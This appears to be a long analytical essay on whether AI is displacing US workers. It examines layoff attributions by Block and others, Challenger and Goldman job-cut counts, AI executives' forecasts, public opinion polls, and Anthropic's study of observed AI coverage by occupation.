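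Marcus wrote only that this "may have been" a layoff with another cause, and that some saw it as an attempt to win back investors. The evidence for this is decent. Before the announcement, Block's shares were worth about a fifth of their 2021 peak. The company had grown during the pandemic from fewer than 4,000 employees at the end of 2019 to more than 12,000 three years later. The cut would leave it with just under 6,000, still more than it had at the end of 2020. Dorsey conceded that Block had overhired. When it dismissed about 930 people in March 2025, he told staff that the purpose was not to replace them with AI.

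None of this shows that Dorsey was insincere in 2026. AI coding tools improved a lot in the year between the two layoffs, and AI may make it easier for an overstaffed company to lay people off. Most likely, overstaffing and AI both contributed, in proportions that outsiders can't work out.

Dorsey's one-year forecast about other companies, which runs until February 2027, is easier to check. Some technology firms have done as he expected, and CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026) lists Snap and Atlassian alongside Block as companies that cited AI for large cuts. But most employers have not, and US employers announced 41% fewer job cuts in total in the first 11 months of 2026 than a year earlier.

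Blaming AI for job cuts that have other causes is called AI-washing. A company that says it is dismissing 1,000 people because sales are poor, or because it hired too many in 2021, admits a problem, whereas saying that AI now does their work makes it look farsighted. If the company sells AI, the claim also advertises its product. Block's jump in share price shows how investors can reward a company for attributing cuts to AI, although they might have welcomed a 40% cut in staff whatever the explanation.

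Some cuts fall between AI-washing and displacement. Andy Challenger is an executive at Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a Chicago firm that helps dismissed workers find new jobs and publishes a monthly count of job cuts. He said in April that the money for the lost jobs is going to AI, whether or not AI is doing the work (quoted in Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*). Suppose a software company dismisses 500 people to help pay for data centers. AI is then a cause of the layoffs, but no machine is doing their work. If the company later spends less on AI, it could afford to hire them back, which is not true of workers whose tasks a machine has taken over.

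### How many US job cuts employers attribute to AI

Challenger, Gray & Christmas counts the job cuts US employers announce and records the reasons they give. It has tracked AI as a separate reason since 2023. On April 2, the day after Marcus's article appeared, the firm reported that AI had been the leading reason for cuts in March, according to Trading Economics' *November US Job Cuts Remain Elevated*.

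| Period | Cuts attributed to AI | Share of all announced cuts |
|---|---|---|
| January to November 2025 | 54,694 | 5% |
| March 2026 | 15,341 | 25% |
| May 2026 | 38,579 | 40% |
| October 2026 | 1,265 | 3% |
| November 2026 | 20,992 | 28% |
| January to November 2026 | 142,393 | 21% |

The 2025 count comes from BenefitsPRO (2025), and the latest counts come from Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026). The total since 2023 is 214,218 job cuts attributed to AI.

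The share of announced job cuts attributed to AI has risen from 5% to 21%, but this exaggerates the growth in those cuts because the total fell. Employers announced 692,510 cuts in the first 11 months of 2026, down from 1,170,821 in the same period of 2025, partly because the wave of federal government layoffs in early 2025 did not recur. If the total had stayed at its 2025 level, the AI share would be 12%. The number of cuts attributed to AI has still risen by 160%, while cuts for all other reasons have halved.

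The swings from month to month are a reason for caution, because a few big announcements can determine a monthly total. The thirtyfold fall between May and October and the recovery in November do not reflect changes in how useful AI was. November's total was probably driven by big announcements. Procter & Gamble, the maker of Tide and Pampers, announced that by 2030 it would cut between 20% and 30% of its jobs in product supply, partly because of AI. According to Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*, consumer products companies announced 16,807 cuts that month, the most since at least 2012. Ohio, where P&G has its headquarters, led all states with 15,790. P&G seems likely to account for most of both figures and much of the AI total.

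P&G's plan shows how such a count can obscure when and why jobs are cut. The company will cut the jobs over about four years, and some may go through retirement. Product supply also includes factories and warehouses, where companies have been installing machines for decades, so ordinary automation may explain part of a cut that is counted under "AI". This matters because Marcus's argument is about current AI, which he thinks can't do most physical work.

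Insurers announced 5,711 cuts in November, a record for the industry, and Allstate cited AI as a factor in its own cuts. "What is different is who is citing it," Andy Challenger said of the November figures. Earlier in the year, it was technology companies that had cited AI. P&G and Allstate have less to gain than a technology company from looking like AI pioneers, so their statements are a little more believable.

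Other large cuts are not evidence either way. Blake (2026), in *List of companies laying off employees in December*, reports that Dreyer's Grand Ice Cream plans to lay off 2,346 workers in California and Maryland in December, and Comcast 875 in Pennsylvania, Washington state and California. The list draws on notices that employers must file before large layoffs, and the federal law behind them does not generally require a company to say why it is cutting jobs.

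Even in 2026, AI was not the reason employers gave most often for job cuts. Market and economic conditions had overtaken it by the end of October, with 130,531 cuts for the year, and led again in November. Elena Magrini, an economist at the labor market analytics firm Lightcast, rejects talk of mass replacement: "Simply put, we are not seeing that in the labor data" (Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026)). Her reading of the data supports Marcus on the scale of displacement, but it doesn't show which of the 142,393 cuts were really about AI. Even if all of them were, they would be hard to find in a workforce of well over 150 million.

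### Jobs that disappear without a layoff

Counts of announced layoffs can also miss displacement. An American company that shed 2,600 jobs the way Klarna did after 2022, by not replacing people who left, would have added nothing to the Challenger count.

In December, Lichtenberg reported in Fortune that Sarah Dong and Joseph Briggs, economists at the bank Goldman Sachs, had counted 208,000 layoffs attributed to AI from May 2023 through October 2026. The Challenger count for almost the same period is about 193,000. The totals are close, but both depend on what companies choose to announce, so their agreement can't confirm that AI caused the layoffs. As Lichtenberg points out, Goldman's count also wouldn't include hiring freezes or teams that slowly shrink as people leave.

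Goldman also models employment in the industries that AI affects most, and as of June it estimated a net loss of about 11,000 jobs a month. The announced layoffs in Goldman's count have averaged only about 5,000 a month since 2023, which suggests that much of the effect comes through reduced hiring. However, the Challenger count averaged 16,000 a month from January to July 2026. Some of those cuts will never happen or had other causes, and some of the jobs may have reappeared elsewhere. At 11,000 a month, AI would be removing less than 0.1% of US jobs a year, which is far from mass displacement but could be painful in a few occupations.

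In the same note, Dong and Briggs estimated that data centers had added 319,000 construction jobs since 2022, relative to the usual trend. Comparing that number with the job losses doesn't establish that AI creates more work than it destroys, because the construction figure is an estimate rather than a headcount, and the work ends when the buildings are finished. A graphic designer who loses her job in Chicago is also unlikely to become an electrician in Louisiana.

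In December, Wilkins (2026) covered Goldman's analysis for Futurism in *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*. Eight months earlier, he had presented Marcus's article as a reason to stop worrying. He quotes Dong's judgment that the impact on the labor market "has become increasingly visible in recent months". He also warns against blaming the layoffs on automation alone, because evidence that AI makes workplaces more productive is still scarce.

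Goldman's economists think larger cuts may come later. In October Briggs estimated that AI could displace one worker in 11, and found that companies have historically held off on automation layoffs until downturns (Lichtenberg (2026), in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). A month later Goldman expected the current "low-hire, low-fire" job market to last one more year (Lichtenberg (2026), in *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*). If Briggs is right about the pattern, a year without a wave of layoffs is weaker evidence about what AI can do than it seems. The wave would also arrive when it is hardest to identify, because in a recession every company has another reason to cut jobs.

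### What would show that AI caused a cut

Suppose the chain of dental practices dismisses two of its ten receptionists and attributes the cuts to its new AI phone system. The claim would be believable if call records showed the system answering the calls those two used to take, if patients got appointments as quickly as before with no more mistakes, and if the chain had not refilled the posts a year later. It would also be important to check for temporary staff and outside call centers, since work can move to them without appearing on the payroll. A comparison with similar practices that did not buy the system would help too, because if they also let receptionists go, the real cause may be a shortage of patients.

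Klarna comes fairly close to meeting this standard for customer service chats. It named the task, published figures on speed and repeat inquiries, and still says that the assistant is doing the work. Its case is weakest on quality, because Siemiatkowski's remarks in 2025 contradict the original press release. There is much less evidence about the rest of Klarna's lost jobs.

Block's case is harder to judge, and time may not settle it. If the company has refilled most of the 4,000 posts by 2028, that will count against Dorsey's explanation. But if it still has 6,000 employees and its products work as well as ever, AI might be the reason, or Block might have employed thousands of people it didn't need. To tell which, one would have to know what work the dismissed employees did and how it gets done now. Dorsey's explanation was about tools and the size of teams, and doesn't cover this.

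## Warnings from AI companies and what voters expected, 2025 to 2026

Klarna and Block were explaining cuts they had already made, but the heads of some AI companies have forecast job losses across the whole economy. Marcus's second reason is that these executives may profit when people believe their forecasts.

### What company leaders predicted

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave the best-known of these warnings in May 2025. He said in an interview for Axios' *A white-collar bloodbath* (2025) that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. The losses would come in technology, finance, law, consulting and other office professions. He wanted AI companies and the government to stop "sugar-coating" this.

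US unemployment was 4.2% at the time. A rate of 10%, the peak after the 2008 financial crisis, would mean roughly ten million more people out of work. Goldman's economists estimated in June 2026 that AI was displacing 11,000 jobs a month. At that rate, displacing ten million would take about 75 years, so the pace would have to increase enormously for Amodei's forecast to come true.

The predicted jump in unemployment could still come in time, because the forecast runs until May 2030. The early end of the range passed in May 2026 without one. In July 2026 Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, argued that AI had caused no material rise in US unemployment, and Fortune (2026) described a "sharp tension" between him and his boss, Amodei. But McCrory was describing the present and Amodei the next few years, so both could be right. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford University,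 also finds little evidence of significant job losses from AI so far. Each year without a jump makes the forecast less likely to come true, since the whole rise would now have to happen in less than three and a half years.

Amodei also framed his warning differently in a January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, where he described AI as a general substitute for human labor. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, and the people who had done them could move to other work. Moving doesn't help if AI can do the other work too. This view conflicts directly with Marcus's fourth reason, that AI is too uneven to replace a whole person.

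Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, set a much earlier date. He told the Financial Times in February 2026 that AI would reach human-level performance on most or all professional tasks. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft AI CEO*, he said that "most of those tasks will be fully automated" within 12 to 18 months, referring to the work of lawyers, accountants, project managers and marketing staff. The headline of Angelo's (2026) Fortune article on the interview, *Microsoft AI chief gives it 18 months*, refers to "all white-collar work", a bigger claim than Suleyman's prediction that most tasks would be automated.

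Suleyman's deadline falls between February and August 2027. He will almost certainly be wrong if he meant that AI will actually be doing most of this work by then. At the end of 2025, people used AI to help with only 5.7% of all work tasks, and help is a long way from full automation. He may come closer if he meant that AI will be able to do most of the tasks. OpenAI's GDPval test consists of work tasks that take people seven hours on average. Fortune (2026) reported in May that expert judges preferred the newest models' answers 83% of the time in a subset of 220 tasks. However, these tasks are self-contained, while much office work consists of finding out what needs to be done.

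### Shumer's essay and Marcus's reply

Matt Shumer, who runs the much smaller AI start-up OthersideAI, published another warning that February. His essay *Something Big Is Happening* drew tens of millions of views on X within days. He compared the moment to February 2020, when most Americans had no idea how much Covid was about to change their lives. He wrote that AI now did the technical work of his job, and that people in law, finance, medicine and other fields would soon have the same experience. He used Amodei's timetable of one to five years, adding that many people in the industry thought it conservative.

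Marcus answered in his newsletter the same week. He objected that Shumer gave no data for his claims about how reliably AI writes complex programs. Shumer had also cited measurements by METR, a research group that estimates the length of tasks AI can complete. Marcus pointed out that METR's headline figure requires success only half the time, and that most of the tasks involve software.

Both points were fair. The point about success rates is somewhat weaker now, because by April AI could complete three-hour software tasks 80% of the time. The point about software still matters, because Shumer was generalizing from one of the jobs in which AI is strongest. Code is much easier to check automatically than a legal brief or a marketing plan.

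The Market Monetarist's *No, AI Will Not Take Your Job Within the next Two Years* (2026), also from February, disputes such deadlines on different grounds. It compares a large language model to a regression, the statistical method economists use to predict one quantity from several others. Banks have used such models to help analysts for decades, and on this view AI is a broader application of the same idea. The post also cites Marcus's long-standing doubts that neural networks can reason abstractly. This is a poor basis for a forecast about jobs, because knowing that a model predicts the next word doesn't tell you what work it can do. Nine months later, a model of this kind helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

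### Do the warnings serve to raise valuations?

Marcus suggests that technology executives may be warning of mass unemployment because they are "covering their bases in case that actually happens", or because they want people to drive up the value of their companies. He doesn't explain how such a forecast would raise a company's value.

Suppose a dental practice pays $50 a month for software that helps its receptionist, who costs it $45,000 a year. If the software could replace her, the seller could charge many times more and still save the practice money. US employers pay over $10 trillion a year in wages, so an investor who thinks AI will take over a tenth of that work sees a possible market of $1 trillion a year. Competition would probably push prices far below the wages saved, especially if Marcus is right that every company sells much the same model. But the motive exists as long as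 investors believe in the larger market.

Anthropic has gone public since April, as In These Times' *Do AI Androids Dream of Electric Layoffs?* mentions, so share prices now matter more directly to the company. The article calls the AI industry a disaster for workers whether it booms or fails.

AI companies' interest in selling their products is a reason to check their projections, but it doesn't make those projections false. Marcus asks only that readers take them "with a grain of salt". That is sensible advice about how far to trust Amodei or Suleyman, but it doesn't settle what will happen to jobs.

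A financial stake in AI can lead someone to predict mass unemployment or to deny it, so the wish to raise valuations is also a poor guide to who gives warnings. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) has invested in OpenAI and many other AI companies, yet in an essay that Fortune covered in May, it rejected the idea of an AI job apocalypse as bad economics and unhelpful marketing. The firm has its own reasons to want the public calm, since frightened voters may demand laws that cost its companies money.

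Some of the people giving these warnings have much less to gain. Hinton, who expects AI to cause mass unemployment, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about its dangers. His mistake about radiologists is a better reason to doubt him than any financial interest. The economist Anton Korinek, then a professor at the University of Virginia, told the New York Times in February that if the pursuit of AGI succeeds, "labor itself becomes optional for the economy". Marcus could accept that claim because it depends on achieving AGI, which he thinks is still far off.

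Marcus and his allies have financial interests too. Angelo (2026) reports in *An AI ‘godfather’ says CEOs hyping job loss are ‘extremely destructive’* that Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton, said chief executives who hype job losses are "extremely destructive" and that their warnings are making high school students depressed. LeCun left Meta to found a company that is developing an alternative to large language models, so he stands to gain if investors lose faith in them. Marcus sells books and newsletter subscriptions to people who share his doubts. These interests don't show that either man is wrong, and Amodei's interests should not be taken as proof that he is wrong either.

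McCrory's essay is also hard to explain if Anthropic simply wants to frighten people, because such a company would hardly want its head of economics to say publicly that the damage hasn't happened. The reassurance may have been useful to a company that would soon be selling shares to the public. But if both alarm and reassurance count as evidence of the same motive, that motive can't be used to predict what the company will say.

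### The alarmed, the patient and the excited

According to Fortune, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, sorted the participants into three camps in April 2026, based on what they expect rather than what they own.

The "alarmed" expect sudden jumps in ability, unlike anything in the history of technology. They point to the huge sums going into AI, AI's growing role in AI research, and scaling laws, the observed pattern that models improve with more training data and computing power. The "patient" include Marcus, the Nobel Prize-winning economist Daron Acemoglu, and the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They expect gaps in ability, false statements by models, and the difficulty of fitting AI into organizations to slow adoption. The "excited", who include Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of a16z, expect AI to bring large benefits.

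Andreessen and Marcus can both predict no mass unemployment soon, but for nearly opposite reasons. Marcus thinks current AI is too weak to replace most workers, while optimists like Andreessen think AI is very powerful but the economy will create enough new work for people. Prof G Media's *Apocalypse No* (2026) likewise treats the fear of a job apocalypse as the latest version of a panic that every generation has about machines.

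Over the past year, AI improved faster than most forecasters expected, but there was still no mass unemployment. Marcus predicted that jobs would hold up, but if AI's weakness were the main thing protecting them, so much improvement should have done more damage. The combination fits better with the optimists' view, or with the other half of the patient camp's argument, that organizations change slowly. The alarmed would also expect to see it shortly before a jump in unemployment, so it doesn't rule out their view.

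### The Data for Progress survey and other polls

Wilkins contrasts Marcus's article with a Data for Progress survey in which a majority expected higher unemployment. He gives no percentage, date, sample size or question wording, so readers can't tell how large that majority was or exactly what it agreed with.

In a separate survey in March 2026, the think tank Data for Progress (2026) asked 1,251 likely voters from web panels about the government's access to AI, and weighted the answers by age, gender, education, race, geography and past vote. If it used a similar sample for the unemployment question, its respondents were probably somewhat older than American adults in general. Older people are less likely to expect AI to reduce jobs, so a survey of all adults might have produced a slightly larger majority.

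Other pollsters, who do publish their wording, have found similar majorities. The share of adults who thought AI was likely to reduce job opportunities rose from 56% in Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) to 70% in its 2026 poll of the same name. CBS News (2026) asked about the number of jobs available in the United States, and Pew Research Center (2026) asked about jobs over the next 20 years. A Reuters/Ipsos poll, described in The State of AI's *The Fear Gap*, asked about people's own households.

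| Poll | Adults surveyed | What respondents thought | Time span | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University, April 2025 | 1,562 | AI is likely to reduce job opportunities | none | 56% |
| Quinnipiac University, March 2026 | 1,397 | AI is likely to reduce job opportunities | none | 70% |
| CBS News, May 2026 | 2,064 | AI will decrease the number of US jobs | none | 65% |
| Reuters/Ipsos, June 2026 | 4,531 | AI could put them or someone in their household out of work | not reported | 53% |
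| Pew Research Center, 2024 | not reported | AI will lead to fewer US jobs | 20 years | 64% |
| Pew Research Center, June 2026 | not reported | AI will lead to fewer US jobs | 20 years | 71% |

In most of these polls, very few people expected AI to create more jobs. In Pew's 2026 poll, 5% thought it would lead to more jobs, 10% thought it would make little difference, and 14% were unsure. In the CBS News poll, 18% expected an increase. The three answers CBS published add up to 100% without a "not sure" option, which may have pushed some undecided people to choose a side.

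Quinnipiac's figure rose by 14 percentage points, which is too much to be chance. The two polls' margins of error were 2.5 and 3.3 points, so the margin for the difference was about four. Quinnipiac finished the earlier poll seven weeks before Amodei's interview with Axios. His warning and others like it may have persuaded people, but their own experience may have too, since the share who had used AI for research rose from 37% to 51% between the two polls. To the extent that people were repeating what they had heard from Amodei, the polls aren't independent evidence that he is right.

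Young people have become more pessimistic. According to Pew Research Center (2026), 73% of adults under 30 now expect fewer jobs, up from 61% in 2024, while the share among people aged 65 and over rose only from 58% to 63%. Quinnipiac found an even wider gap in March, with 81% of Generation Z expecting fewer opportunities but only 57% of the oldest group, people born between 1928 and 1945. White-collar and blue-collar workers gave nearly identical answers, at 71% and 73%. A question about their own jobs might show a difference between these workers if the public shared Marcus's view that physical work is much safer.

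The newest of these polls had a similar result. CivicScience surveyed more than 7,300 adults for Axios between October 1 and 26, 2026. *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that they expected AI to help the economy grow without adding jobs. The overall score for feelings about AI was 42 out of 100, which is slightly negative.

### How much the wording matters

In June, Ipsos (2026) surveyed 1,533 people for the advocacy group Groundwork. Asked to choose between two statements, 67% chose the one saying AI would make work worse by eliminating jobs and putting workers under more pressure, over the one saying it would improve work by freeing people from repetitive tasks. Someone who expects more pressure but no job losses would probably make the same choice, so the 67% doesn't measure how many people expect job losses.

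Being concerned about job losses is also different from expecting them. In December 2025 Napolitan News Service (2025) found that 77% of registered voters were at least somewhat concerned about AI taking American workers' jobs, but a voter can reasonably be concerned about something she thinks has a one-in-ten chance of happening. Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) asked whether AI's impact on "employment and jobs" over ten years would be positive or negative. A respondent could answer "negative" because she expects lower pay or duller work, even if she thinks the number of jobs won't change.

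Some pollsters also have motives of their own. ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* (2026) attacks a survey by Blue Rose Research as a "Democratic Party messaging document" because the survey's last slide is about which statements on AI increase support for Democrats. That is a good reason to read the questions closely. But ITIF is a think tank that gets money from technology companies, and its objection is another argument from motive. Blue Rose Research (2026) also reported that 44% of respondents were optimistic about AI's future development and 41% were pessimistic, a result that a pollster trying to frighten people would not invent.

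People are much less worried about their own jobs than about everyone else's. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 30% of workers were at least somewhat concerned that AI might make their jobs obsolete, up from 21% a year earlier. Workers can consistently expect AI to reduce the number of jobs and expect to keep their own, although Quinnipiac's researchers called the difference between these views a "Workforce Paradox" in 2025. If AI eliminated one job in ten, everyone who expected fewer jobs would be right, and so would nine out of ten workers who expected to keep theirs.

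The Reuters/Ipsos figure of 53% is higher than Quinnipiac's 30% partly because the Reuters/Ipsos question was easier to say yes to. It included other members of the household, and it was about what AI could do. If both members of a couple work and each independently has a 30% chance of being worried, the chance that at least one is worried is 1 − 0.7 × 0.7, or 51%. Real couples probably tend to share worries, and many households have only one worker or none, so including the household explains only part of the difference.

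### Why the voters and Marcus may both be right

"AI is likely to increase unemployment" is a very weak prediction, since voters could give pollsters that answer whether they expected a slight rise or Amodei's 20%. The US labor force is about 170 million people, so if AI raised the unemployment rate from 4.2% to 4.5%, about half a million more people would be out of work. The voters would then be right, but so would Marcus in saying that most workers had nothing to fear yet.

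The time span matters just as much, because Pew's question runs to 2046. Marcus expects things to change someday, so someone who agreed with his whole article could still tell Pew that there will be fewer jobs in 20 years. To find out who disagrees with him, a pollster would have to ask something like whether AI will raise unemployment above 8% by the end of 2028.

"More unemployment" and "fewer jobs" are also separate predictions. The unemployment rate counts people who have no job and are looking for one. If AI replaces a receptionist in March and she starts work at a hotel in September, unemployment is higher for six months, but the total number of jobs may end up unchanged. If she retires instead, there may be one fewer job, but she doesn't count as unemployed. The Data for Progress majority could therefore be right and Pew's wrong, or vice versa.

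### What polls can show about future employment

A poll can measure what people believe and whether they are changing their minds, but not how many jobs there will be in 2030, because most respondents know nothing about the future that economists don't. If 70% of adults expect fewer jobs, that doesn't mean there is a 70% chance of fewer jobs. The public's record of predicting AI progress isn't encouraging either, although Todd found that people had expected too little.

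Poll respondents also face no consequences for giving a frightening answer. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports on a survey of 3,008 registered voters in May and June. In it, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction and many thought it could lead to mass unemployment, but only 6% of all respondents named AI as one of their two most important issues. In March, Fox News (2026) found that 66% of voters were very or extremely concerned about AI, compared with 86% for inflation and 73% for unemployment. People who truly expected AI to put them out of work within a year or two would presumably rank it higher.

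Workers know some things that economists don't, such as whether their manager has just bought a system that does half their work. Asking people about their own workplace over the next year is therefore more useful than asking them about the country over 20 years. Asking employers how many people they plan to hire would be better still, although such plans can change, as Klarna's have more than once.

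Expectations can affect employment even when they are wrong. If enough students avoid accounting because they expect AI to do it, the country will have too few accountants, just as Hinton's advice could have worsened the shortage of radiologists. Voters can also slow AI down. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 74% thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI, and 65% opposed an AI data center in their own community. If they get their way, companies may automate fewer jobs than voters expected.

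## Anthropic's study of AI's potential and actual use at work

For his third reason, Marcus cites Anthropic's own research against Amodei's warnings. He writes that the company projects great potential for AI "in fields like finance and architecture", but that "observed AI coverage" was "a comically small fraction" of that potential.

Anthropic published *Labor market impacts of AI*, by Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, on March 5, 2026, less than four weeks before Marcus's article. Massenkoff and McCrory call their measure "observed exposure" but also use "coverage" for the same numbers. "Observed coverage" is clearer, because exposure usually means what AI could do rather than what people use it for.

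### How the measure works

Massenkoff and McCrory start from O*NET, a US government database that lists the tasks in about 800 occupations. To find out which tasks AI could help with, they use ratings from a 2023 study by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues. A task scores 1 if a large language model alone could at least halve the time it takes, 0.5 if the model would need extra software to do so, and 0 otherwise.

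To find out what people use AI for, they take Claude conversations from August and November 2025, which Anthropic's software had matched to O*NET tasks. They count a feasible task as covered if it appears often enough in work-related conversations. A covered task gets full weight if Claude does it automatically and half weight if Claude helps a person do it. They then average across the tasks in an occupation according to how much working time each one takes. In simplified form:

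observed coverage = the sum, over all tasks, of (share of working time × weight)

Data entry keyers, who type information from documents into databases, have an observed coverage of 67%, mainly because Claude automates much of that typing. The paper does not give the time shares behind this figure, so the ones in this example are invented. Suppose a keyer spends 60% of her week entering data, 14% checking for errors and 26% on other work. If Claude automates the data entry, helps with the checking and does none of the other work, her occupation's coverage is 60% × 1 + 14% × 0.5 + 26% × 0 = 67%.

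AI could in theory speed up some tasks that aren't covered, such as authorizing drug refills. Eloundou and colleagues gave this task a 1, but Massenkoff and McCrory have not seen Claude doing it.

The weighting creates part of the gap between potential and use. If everyone in an occupation used Claude to help with every task but never let it work alone, observed coverage would be only 50%. But a task can count as covered even if most of the people who do it never use AI, so 67% coverage doesn't mean that AI does two-thirds of the country's data entry.

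### Is it a "comically small fraction"?

Yanatma (2026), in *How AI will reshape work*, an article for Euronews, gives the figures for groups of occupations.

| Occupational group | Theoretical | Observed | Observed as a share of theoretical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer and math | 94.3% | 35.8% | 38% |
| Office and administrative | 90% | 34.3% | 38% |
| Business and finance | 94.3% | 28.4% | 30% |
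| Sales | 62% | 26.9% | 43% |
| Legal | 89% | 20.4% | 23% |
| Architecture and engineering | 84.8% | about 4% | 5% |

Massenkoff and McCrory's text has a slightly lower observed figure for computer and math, 33%.

Marcus's phrase "comically small" is fair for architecture and engineering, but not for business and finance, where observed coverage is 28%, even though that is well below the theoretical 94%. The measure counts help from Claude only half, so the covered tasks in business and finance could take up as much as 57% of working time. Massenkoff and McCrory also name financial analysts among the most exposed workers.

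The phrase is wrong for the most covered occupations. Coverage is 75% for computer programmers, 70% for customer service representatives, 67% for data entry keyers and medical record specialists, and 65% for market research analysts. Cooks, bartenders and motorcycle mechanics are among the 30% of workers whose occupations have no coverage.

The theoretical figures come from Eloundou and colleagues, though Marcus also writes as if they were Anthropic's own projection. Eloundou and colleagues had in mind the models of early 2023, and assumed that a model working alone could take in no more than 2,000 words and knew nothing about recent events. Today's models can do far more, so some of the ratings are probably too low. But the ratings measure whether a model could save time on a task, and an accountant who uses a model to halve the time a tax return takes still has to do the rest of the work.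 The caption of Anthropic's chart describes the figures as the share of tasks that models "could theoretically perform", which is a much stronger claim.

That chart circulated widely in March. *How did Anthropic measure AI's "theoretical capabilities" in the job market?* (2026) notes that, at a glance, it implies AI could do at least 80% of the tasks in a wide range of occupations. 404 Media reported that the technology journalist Christopher Mims argued the theoretical figures were totally made up. That goes too far, since Eloundou and colleagues had rated as feasible 97% of the tasks that appeared in Claude's usage data. The ratings are a decent guide to where people will find AI useful, but they don't reliably show how much of a job it could take over. Because the theoretical total is so uncertain, the small fraction of it that people actually use AI for is little evidence of how good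 AI is.

### Unemployment and hiring

Massenkoff and McCrory also tested whether workers in highly covered occupations were more likely to become unemployed. They used the Current Population Survey, the monthly survey used to calculate the US unemployment rate, which asks unemployed people about their last job. They measured how the difference in unemployment rates between the quarter of workers with the highest coverage and the 30% who had none had changed since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022.

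If unemployment rose from 3% to 4% in the first group and from 5% to 5.5% in the second, this method would attribute the difference between the two increases, half a percentage point, to AI. It filters out anything that affects both groups equally, such as a general slowdown.

Anthropic's researchers found "no systematic increase in unemployment for highly exposed workers since late 2022". Their estimate of the increase was slightly above zero, but too small to distinguish from chance. They also found no clear effect when they set the cutoff for "highly exposed" anywhere from the median to the 95th percentile, or when they used unemployment insurance claims instead of the survey.

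Wilkins quotes this finding but Marcus leaves it out, even though it supports his case more directly than the usage figures do. Wilkins's quotation omits the second half of the sentence, in which Massenkoff and McCrory report "suggestive evidence" that hiring of younger workers has slowed in the same occupations.

The test can detect a difference of about one percentage point. It would clearly show unemployment in the most covered group doubling from 3% to 6%, as the national rate doubled in the recession of 2007–2009. But that group is a quarter of the US labor force, or more than 40 million people, so one point is over 400,000 workers. At the 11,000 lost jobs a month that Goldman's economists estimated, losses would take about three years to reach that number, even if they were all in these occupations and nobody found a new job. The test is good evidence against a white-collar disaster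 by early 2026, but it could miss losses at the rate Goldman estimated.

The two groups are also very different. The highly covered workers earn 47% more on average and are almost four times as likely to have a graduate degree. During the pandemic, unemployment rose much more among the uncovered workers, who mostly have to work in person. If something other than AI was raising unemployment among cooks and bartenders after 2022, it could have hidden an effect of AI on analysts and programmers.

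Unemployment figures can easily miss young people who never got a first job, because they have no previous occupation to report. Massenkoff and McCrory therefore looked at how often people aged 22 to 25 started new jobs. About 2% of them started a job in an uncovered occupation each month, and this rate stayed stable. The rate for highly covered occupations fell by about half a percentage point, and its average since ChatGPT's release was 14% lower than in 2022.

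The result is barely statistically significant, and people over 25 showed no such decline. Some of the young people may have stayed in their old jobs, found other work or gone back to school. Still, this is the pattern to expect if employers respond to AI as Klarna did, by not replacing people who leave.

### Why use falls short of potential

Marcus thinks the gap shows that AI can't do what executives say it can. Some evidence supports him. Anthropic's January 2026 report in its Economic Index, a series on how people use Claude, found that Claude succeeds less often at tasks that take people longer. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar bloodbath*, reports that McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, wrote in July that AI's abilities were "stubbornly jagged" and that there was no job in O*NET for which Claude handled every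 task. Marcus makes the same point in his fourth reason.

However, employers and workers may also be slow to use AI for things it can already do. Massenkoff and McCrory mention legal constraints, the need for particular software and the time it takes people to check results. For example, a model might be able to process drug refill requests well, but a pharmacy might still be unable to let it.

The best evidence for slow adoption comes from *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026), which asked a nationally representative sample of US workers which of their tasks they used generative AI for. For most tasks, fewer than half of the workers who did them used AI, and the share never exceeded 70%. Almost nobody would keep using AI for a task if it were useless, so AI's limited ability can't be the only obstacle to adoption. Clerical workers used AI less than the theoretical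 ratings would suggest. Bick and colleagues think this may be due to modest technology skills and to compliance and privacy rules.

Anthropic also found that people with more experience of AI use it for more of their tasks, so its use will probably keep spreading. But some of the non-users may have tried AI and found that it didn't help. AI may help one accountant and not another with the same task in O*NET, because their clients can be very different.

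Massenkoff and McCrory expect observed coverage to grow until it matches the theoretical figures, though they give no date. To the extent that slow adoption explains the gap, the gap could close without the "more radical advances" that Marcus thinks are necessary. His third reason is therefore good evidence about early 2026 but does not fit well with his conclusion about the next decade. However, closing the gap need not cause mass displacement, because much of the new use could be augmentation.

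### The limits of data from one company's users

Anthropic's data include only Claude. If an engineering firm uses ChatGPT or Microsoft's Copilot, that use doesn't count toward observed coverage, so the figures for AI as a whole are probably higher.

Claude's users are also far from typical workers. Yin and Ogut (2026), in *Who Uses AI?*, report that computer and math occupations account for 32% of consumer conversations with Claude and 52% of conversations by businesses, but 3.4% of US employment. Food preparation workers hold 8.8% of jobs but account for 0.7% of conversations.

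Yin and Ogut rebuilt Massenkoff and McCrory's measure with ten different sets of usage data from Claude and Copilot. They then used each version to estimate the relationship between AI exposure and employment after 2022, keeping everything else the same. Replacing Claude's consumer data with its business data reversed the sign of the relationship. Adjusting Anthropic's data to match the US workforce removed 93% of the estimated effect.

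The same problem affects one of the original paper's results. Massenkoff and McCrory found that for every additional 10 percentage points of coverage, the government's projection of an occupation's growth to 2034 was 0.6 points lower, which they took as some validation of their measure. According to Yin and Ogut, 45% of that relationship comes from the kinds of people who use Claude. The original measure is probably somewhat less sensitive to who uses Claude than Yin and Ogut's rebuilt version, because it depends only on whether a task appears often enough, while theirs depends on how many conversations each occupation accounts for.

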